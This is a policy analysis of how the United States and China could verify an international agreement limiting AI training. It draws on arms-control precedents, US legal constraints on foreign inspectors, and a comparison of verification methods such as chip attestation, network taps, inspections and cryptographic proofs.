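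Regional inspection seems less promising for AI than it was for the nuclear programmes of Brazil and Argentina. Those countries owned the plants they opened to each other, but if Malaysia and Singapore inspected each other's data centres, they would be inspecting the work of American and Chinese companies, whose governments would want a say. India and Pakistan have comparable reasons to distrust each other, but their relations have not improved as Brazil's and Argentina's did before they created ABACC. The part worth copying is probably the legal arrangement, in which an international inspectorate works alongside a regional one and each can check the other's conclusions.

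Shared proofs would remove much of the inequality that India and Brazil objected to, because Brazil could check an American proof as easily as China could. But proofs of whole training runs aren't practical yet, and they would not reveal hidden chips. In the meantime, a nonaligned country could host the jointly guarded data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. The United Arab Emirates has the money and electricity, but its dependence on American chips might worry China. Brazil's membership in China's new organisation might worry the United States, though probably less than a site in Russia would.

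## Would the United States accept the same checks?

India and Brazil objected above all to rules that exempted the great powers. China would have a similar complaint if the United States wanted inspectors in Chinese data centres but kept Chinese inspectors out of American ones.

The United States has accepted a rival's inspectors before. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet teams monitored a private company's missile plant in Utah for 13 years. In March 1987, during the negotiations, American officials also proposed short-notice inspections of any site that looked suspicious, but they withdrew the proposal that August. By then it seemed that Moscow might agree, and American intelligence agencies and weapons makers had begun to think about what Soviet inspectors would ask to see in the United States.

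### Refusals and exceptions

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added some. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared certain laboratories and factories, received a limited number of randomly chosen visits, and accepted investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that the visits would not expose violators, because peaceful biology uses much the same equipment as a weapons programme, but would put the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies at risk. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken its controls on exports of biological materials.

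Mahley's first argument was reasonable, but the United States also had secrets to protect. Six weeks later the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy. Officials called both projects defensive, but the United States had not declared them to the convention's other members. Nobody has shown that these projects caused the refusal. A Chinese negotiator could oppose visits to data centres with almost the same case Mahley made, since permitted and forbidden training runs use the same chips and the sites are full of trade secrets.

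The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. This includes challenge inspections, which the convention does not let a host refuse. If the United States and China both passed such a law for AI, challenge inspections would in effect be voluntary.

Congress also barred inspectors from sending chemical samples to laboratories outside the United States. AI verification could work under a similar rule, because in Cankaya's design each side's computers examine the data in a closed room at the host's site.

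The American agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1980, excludes activities of "direct national security significance". The United States lists the civilian facilities that the agency may inspect and can remove any of them. The agency has usually chosen only a handful to inspect. The national security exclusion does little harm because, as in China, the inspectors aren't there to check for nuclear weapons.

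An AI limit would bind the United States itself, so an exclusion for classified work would be much more dangerous. The parties could cap the number of exempt chips. A training run that the illustrative agreement forbids would take a year on about 7,900 chips, but the Pentagon and the Chinese army would probably each want many more exempted.

### Chinese inspectors in an American data centre

Private companies own most large American data centres, and the Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a federal safety inspector needed a warrant to enter a business whose owner objected. A treaty can't override this constitutional protection. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required an administrative warrant for a routine inspection if the owner refused consent. Judges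 can grant an administrative warrant without evidence of a crime if the inspection follows a neutral plan. For a challenge inspection, the Senate required a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

Random visits to declared data centres would therefore be easier to arrange than visits based on an accusation. If China suspected a secret training run but would not share its intelligence, an American judge might have no grounds to issue a warrant. The US government could avoid much of this difficulty by making consent to inspections a condition of federal contracts or of a licence to run large numbers of chips.

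A permanent device, such as a compulsory network tap, raises a different problem because the property owner could claim compensation. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a New York law that required landlords to let a cable company attach wires and small boxes to their buildings. It ruled that even this small occupation took the landlord's property, so the landlord was entitled to compensation. Compensating owners would make taps more expensive but would not rule them out.

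Procurement law could be a bigger obstacle to Chinese-made taps. Section 889 of the 2019 defence act bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that rely on telecommunications equipment from Huawei and certain other Chinese firms. The defence secretary can extend the ban to other suppliers linked to the Chinese government. A data-centre company that installed a Chinese tap could therefore lose its government customers unless Congress made an exception.

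Inspectors would also see things unrelated to the agreement, such as the layout of custom chips, the names of customers and the site's security arrangements. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen counts as exporting it to China, even inside the United States. Managed access could hide some of these details, and escorts could stay with the inspectors, as they did with Soviet teams.

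Classified work is harder to accommodate. Cloud companies run the most secret government work in separate data centres, which an agreement could exempt up to the cap. But the companies that train the leading models also work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) says these companies have become central collaborators in American national security. A Chinese inspector who learned how a commercial model worked might also learn the weaknesses of a military system built on it.

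### Huawei and the fear of theft

China's suspicion of Nvidia resembles the American suspicion of Huawei, which makes telephone network equipment as well as AI chips. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Huawei could not be trusted to be free of Chinese state influence, though its public report did not prove a backdoor existed. The United States later restricted exports to Huawei and paid small telephone companies to remove its equipment. American officials often cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires organisations to assist the intelligence services, and China's regulator likewise cited an American bill when it summoned Nvidia over the H20.

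Some of the fear on each side comes from knowing what its own spies do. In 2014, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei's headquarters. The agency was looking for links between Huawei and the Chinese army, but it also wanted to use Huawei's equipment to spy on the company's customers.

Britain tried to settle its doubts about Huawei by examining the company's equipment. From 2010, specialists studied its code at a centre that Huawei funded and British officials oversaw. In 2019 the oversight board reported serious flaws, which British experts blamed on poor engineering rather than the Chinese state. But the specialists could not confirm that British networks were running the code they had studied. In 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, after new American sanctions made the company's future chips harder to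 vouch for. Nine years of access to the code had not settled Britain's doubts, so a similar review would be unlikely to persuade Washington to accept a Chinese monitoring device.

Americans also fear that China will copy their models. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had already called for a crackdown on distillation, as Willison noted on a software blog that summer. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but the American companies' terms of use restrict it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials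 defended it as a standard technique.

The accusations make it harder to argue in Washington for letting Chinese inspectors near a model. But distillation requires only a customer account, so keeping inspectors out would not prevent it. Inspectors might do more damage by stealing the weights, which would give China the model itself, not just an imitation.

Distillation also gives Chinese developers a reason to resist verification. If a Chinese company had to let American computers re-run parts of its training, the re-runs might reveal thousands of answers from Claude or ChatGPT in the data. Verification could also expose smuggled chips. A zero-knowledge proof of how much computing the run used would let the company keep the data hidden.

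### What Americans were proposing in late 2026

The Trump administration opposes the international rules that verification would enforce. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework for governing AI and told governments to approach the technology "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts this position with Xi's.

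Reports differ on what kind of AI regulation Trump opposed in his speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither version leaves much room for a treaty with inspectors. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead. Only the first wording would leave room for strict American rules.

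The administration is more open to checks at home. In September it signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies have promised minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and an external auditor to verify the safety of their models (Sputnik, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). An auditor the companies hire would do little to reassure China, but the auditor's work might show which records a company can hand over without harm.

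Many employees of the leading AI companies want the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown. On 28 July employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that companies and countries were under pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The request does not mention China or inspectors, and it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Leicht and Singer consider verification tools essential to such an effort but call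 the science behind them "nascent".

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that every leading company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and modelled it on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Democratic countries would then coordinate with one another, and finally with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic committed itself to the evaluator access and had begun working with such evaluators by November. State politicians were also discussing verification, and a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asked the companies for a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

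In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and called a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei said in December he would accept a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks nobody can yet verify such a freeze. But keeping the export controls would make a freeze harder to verify, because they give China a reason to hide its smuggled chips.

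China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think the dismissal reflects rivalry with the United States more than a permanent position, and that Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

Anthropic has accepted evaluators with employee-like access, which is more intrusive than anything China would be likely to request. American companies would therefore object to Chinese inspectors mainly because of who they worked for. But Anthropic can choose and dismiss its evaluators, which it could not do with inspectors under a treaty.

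### Which method asks least?

| Method | What the United States would have to allow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by American chips | Companies send signed logs to China | China has little reason to believe them |
| Proofs about finished models | Companies send proofs to China | They don't cover training or hidden models |
| Chinese-made network taps | Chinese equipment stays on company cables | Procurement law, compensation and fear of backdoors |
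| Chinese inspectors | A rival's officials enter the building | Warrants, trade secrets and classified work |

The United States would have to concede least under attestation, because American companies would be reporting on themselves with American keys. Beijing would distrust those reports for the same reason that Washington would distrust reports from Huawei's chips.

Proofs require only slightly more, and China could check them without relying on American hardware. The legal obstacles are also smaller, since American courts generally let agencies demand relevant business records without a warrant. A demand to compute a new proof goes a little beyond that, so Congress would be wise to authorise it explicitly. For every method, Amodo recommends that the parties agree on a few narrow claims and that the host withhold its weights, training data, customer data and unrelated details of the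 site. One such claim is that certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones.

The United States would also lose less than China by declaring how many chips it has. American companies publish a lot about their data centres, and Nvidia's sales are much easier to track than smuggled chips.

### Should Washington offer access first?

States have gone first before. In 1967, while governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA. West Germany, Japan and other states without nuclear weapons had complained that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The offer answered part of that complaint, though the treaty remained unequal. The Soviet Union went further in October 1987, when it showed foreign visitors its chemical weapons at Shikhany. Soviet experts visited an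 American chemical depot in Utah the next month, and in 1990 the two countries agreed to destroy most of their stocks.

An American offer of equal access could also show whether China is willing to be inspected. Beijing can now avoid stating its own terms by saying that Washington wants to inspect China without being inspected itself. If Beijing refused equal access, other governments would have more reason to doubt its calls for international cooperation on AI.

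The case against going first is that a mistake could be permanent, because nobody can take back stolen weights. China could accept the access, learn how the site protects itself and then refuse to reciprocate. It might also doubt that the offer would last, because the United States has left the INF and Open Skies treaties and a new treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. Retreating from the offer could also embarrass the United States, as its 1987 retreat over inspections of suspicious sites did even though the two governments were close to a deal.

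Before China had agreed to anything, Washington could make a small offer by inviting Chinese engineers to test their own instruments on a rack of older chips running a model whose weights are already public, in a building with no government work. There would be almost nothing to steal, whereas opening a leading company's main data centre that early would be reckless. A rack is too small a part of US computing power for the visit to show that the United States was keeping to any limit, but it would show whether Washington could get a Chinese device through customs, procurement law and the security agencies.

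American officials should first test the inspections at home. Several governments, including the United States, held trial inspections at their own chemical plants before the Chemical Weapons Convention. A team of Americans playing Chinese inspectors could spend a week in a commercial data centre trying to steal information they were not supposed to see. Washington would then know how much access it could safely offer before it proposed anything to Beijing.

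## Does combining methods make a scheme easier to accept?

Washington and Beijing could combine several methods. In 2025, three groups of researchers published complete schemes that use several kinds of evidence, so that a weakness in one matters less. A host would have to judge each scheme by all its requirements.

### Three packages

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features in the AI chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, once complete, should be able to verify an agreement by itself, so two states could in principle start with the layers they dislike least. The layers that use people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the equipment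 until engineers have made much more progress.

The scheme covers only computing projects that take thousands of chips several months. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. But the whistleblower programmes are more intrusive than they sound, because both governments would have to legalise reports that normally count as spying and not punish the people who make them. For example, an engineer in Shenzhen would have to be free to tell American officials about a secret training run, and an engineer in San Francisco would have to be free to tell Chinese officials.

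Harack and colleagues designed their scheme for harder conditions, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres, training methods improve quickly, and a treaty might have to cover secret military work. The host would let the other side inspect and monitor the hardware in its data centres, and the jointly guarded data centre would check the host's data. The host could commit to the data using existing chip features, new devices on the network, or both. Using both would prevent stolen chip keys from ruining all the evidence.

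Harack and colleagues suggest two concessions to armed forces. An army could keep its chips in sealed, monitored containers and move them to places the verifying state doesn't know. It could also delay sharing data until the data was less sensitive, though a long delay would give a violator a head start. They think inspectors walking through a data centre would learn little beyond the layout, hardware and cabling they had come to check.

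Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, ask for far more. Their draft for MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in the illustrative agreement, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban would have covered the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Governments would locate existing chips, bring them together in monitored facilities, and track new ones from the factory. States would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). At the rate assumed for the illustrative agreement, 16 of these chips would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴.

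The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power. A host would therefore have to let others check what its scientists were working on, partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The United States and China would lead the governing council, and the coalition could impose sanctions on countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues concede that secrets could leak under their agreement, that the United States would have to give up its lead, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

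Much of the difference in intrusiveness comes from where the rule sets the limit on computing. In the earlier example of 50,000 declared chips, the verifying state could rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations by accounting for a little over 42 per cent of the chips' time over 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ needs only a hundredth as much computing, so the verifying state would have to account for more than 99 per cent. A government that wanted less intrusive checks could achieve more by negotiating a higher limit than by redesigning the devices.

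### Five methods and four questions

The table applies the questions about leaks, control, forgery and burdens to each kind of evidence.

| Method | Would it leak secrets? | Would it give a rival control? | Could the host fake the evidence? | Would the burdens be equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Some, because reports can show where chips are and how busy they are | Yes, because the designer signs the firmware and can revoke certificates | Yes, if it designed the chips or can extract their keys | No, because American companies design the best chips |
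| Separate devices | Little, if both sides can check what leaves the site | Little, if the devices only record | With difficulty, though the devices miss anything that bypasses them | Nearly, if each side supplies its own processors |
| Inspections | Few or many, depending on what is nearby and what visitors may read | No, because the host can shut the door | Not easily at a site that inspectors visit, but it can hide others | Not quite, because China has smuggled chips to hide and the United States has more advanced models to protect |
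| Proofs | Almost none beyond the result | No, because the host makes the file itself | No for committed data, but it can leave out a whole run | Nearly, though whoever writes the tests has an advantage |
| National technical means | Yes, and the host can't set the terms | No, unless spying turns into sabotage | Partly, by hiding small sites | No, because the state with better satellites and spies learns more |

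Proofs do best on the first three questions, but only satellites and spies might find a hidden data centre without the host's consent. Harack and colleagues doubt, however, that satellites and spies can reliably show what the chips inside are computing. A state that learned of a violation from a spy might also keep quiet to protect its source.

### How extra layers help and hurt

When states combine several methods, each one can be less intrusive. In the earlier example of a site shared with the military, deterring the host required a 75 per cent chance of detection, but satellites and spies provided only 30 per cent. Suppose a sealed device could catch 65 per cent of violations without revealing anything else. If it failed independently of the satellites and spies, together they would catch about 75 per cent, and the two states could make a deal without any visits.

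Combining several methods also lets the two states trust different equipment. China could disregard reports from American chips and rely on its own network taps, while the United States gave more weight to inspections and chip records.

Combining methods works only if together they cover every way to cheat. Baker and colleagues assume that a careful cheat would choose the violation the verifying state is least likely to detect. If satellites were the only way to find hidden sites, adding a fifth method at declared sites would do nothing to deter a host from building a hidden site.

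Each added layer also increases the risks to the host. If each of six layers had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking a model's weights, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one did. If each had a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, an honest host would have an 11 per cent chance of facing at least one accusation. Requiring two layers to agree before an accusation would cut that to about 0.6 per cent, but a violation that only one layer could detect would then go unchallenged.

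A host also has to accept every layer the treaty requires. If China would accept proofs but not interviews, a treaty that required both would fail. The treaty could instead set the level of confidence the verifying state needs and let each host choose from several approved combinations. Harack and colleagues see this kind of flexibility as grounds for cautious optimism, because negotiators who can trade coverage, timing, location and certainty against one another are more likely to find terms everyone can accept. But if China chose devices and the United States chose inspections, each could complain that the other had the lighter burden.

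### Does technology create willingness?

Gorbachev accepted inspectors before negotiators had solved the technical problems of verification. The Center for Humane Technology therefore overstates the role of technology when it credits nuclear agreements largely to tools for counting warheads and telling weapons from power plants. Some advocates of verification similarly think better tools would make states accept more.

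Satellites are better evidence for this view because they made limits on long-range missiles possible while Moscow still refused inspectors. Harack and colleagues note that before 1987 states verified every nuclear arms agreement without the other side's cooperation.

Others think states accept checks when they want an agreement, and that the existing tools are good enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question staff and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. The article argues that this would sacrifice less secrecy than it seems, because rivals can already steal secrets by hacking the companies or bribing their employees.

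That argument is partly right in theory, since an inspector does no extra harm by seeing what a spy has already reported. But governments don't behave as if their companies' secrets were already lost. A month after the article appeared, the United States was accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. Whole-lab inspection would also do little to detect a laboratory that inspectors didn't know about, so the article adds chip tracking, which depends on manufacturers' records.

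The best evidence for the political view is that New START inspections ended while their methods still worked. Recent diplomacy points the same way. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda when Trump and Xi met in September 2026, but the meeting produced only a dialogue and an incident channel, with no limit to verify. That outcome fits the doubts in the headline of Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published shortly before the meeting, although the full headline added "Don’t count them out either."

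Chatham House considers enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both countries at present. It says China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes, and the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry by treaty. Proofs or a jointly guarded room might overcome China's objection because they keep the weights hidden, but they would not change American incentives. Beijing has never publicly ruled out outside access, so its position may be less fixed than Chatham House suggests.

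*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) combines the two views. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the rivals need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. They would choose warning signs in advance and slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared. Neither would have to trust the other if cheating were easy enough to detect and its consequences serious enough to deter it.

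Some of Wagman's warning signs are much easier to check than others. A verifying state might detect an unusual rise in computing by monitoring power use, but it would probably need something close to whole-lab inspection to learn how much AI research the AI was doing by itself. A pact without trust could therefore require more access than a plain limit on training runs.

A shared interest in restraint may not be enough either. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. If that is right, leaders may have proposed no limit because they see their interests differently, or because they don't believe anyone could check compliance. Better technology would help only with the second problem.

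The 1963 test ban suggests that political will makes a treaty possible, while technology limits what it can cover. The Cuban missile crisis, ten months earlier, probably helped create that will, but the available technology limited the ban to tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

Political interest therefore better explains when states agree, and technology better explains how much they can agree on. Consent matters more for AI than it did for the missile limits of the 1970s, because satellites cannot observe computations. But waiting for political will before building the verification tools would be a mistake. A government frightened by an AI disaster might want an agreement within weeks, while Harack and colleagues estimate that full-scale verification would need at least a year of serious preparation, and perhaps a few.

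### From spare computers to frontier sites

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular exchanges between technical experts, in which neither side has to trade concessions. Limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides had built some trust. Dong objects to putting trust first, but early steps that put little at risk should suit both approaches. One possible sequence would be:

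1. Officials compare how they test models and respond to incidents.
2. Engineers try out each other's monitoring devices on old chips running public models.
3. Each state commits to the training records of a few commercial models and lets the other check random parts in a closed room.
4. Each state admits inspectors and devices to a commercial data centre that only runs finished models.
5. Each state declares all its large stocks of AI chips, including military ones, and lets the other check the total.
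6. Both states monitor the sites that train their most advanced models.

The first step could be useful even if the others never happened. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system for registering and testing models, and that future advances in AI safety may come from China. The second and third steps would show whether the equipment worked. None of the first four steps could verify a national limit on training, because each host would choose what the other side saw.

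The two states are most likely to refuse the fifth step, because a complete declaration would expose China's smuggled chips and show each country how much computing power the other's armed forces had. American companies might object more strongly to the sixth step, which would bring Chinese devices close to their best models. But the fifth would come first, and the states couldn't skip it, because monitoring known training sites would give little assurance if either had a million chips elsewhere.

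Several concessions could make the fifth step easier. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin with the newest chips and add older ones later. Each state could also commit to a complete list of its sites without revealing the list, then reveal a few randomly chosen entries at a time. If American intelligence later found an unfamiliar data centre in China, Washington could ask Beijing to show that it had been on the list from the start. Beijing would not have to reveal all its sites at once, and it could not quietly add one after somebody found it. But Washington would have to reveal that it knew about the site, and China could still refuse to reveal the entry.
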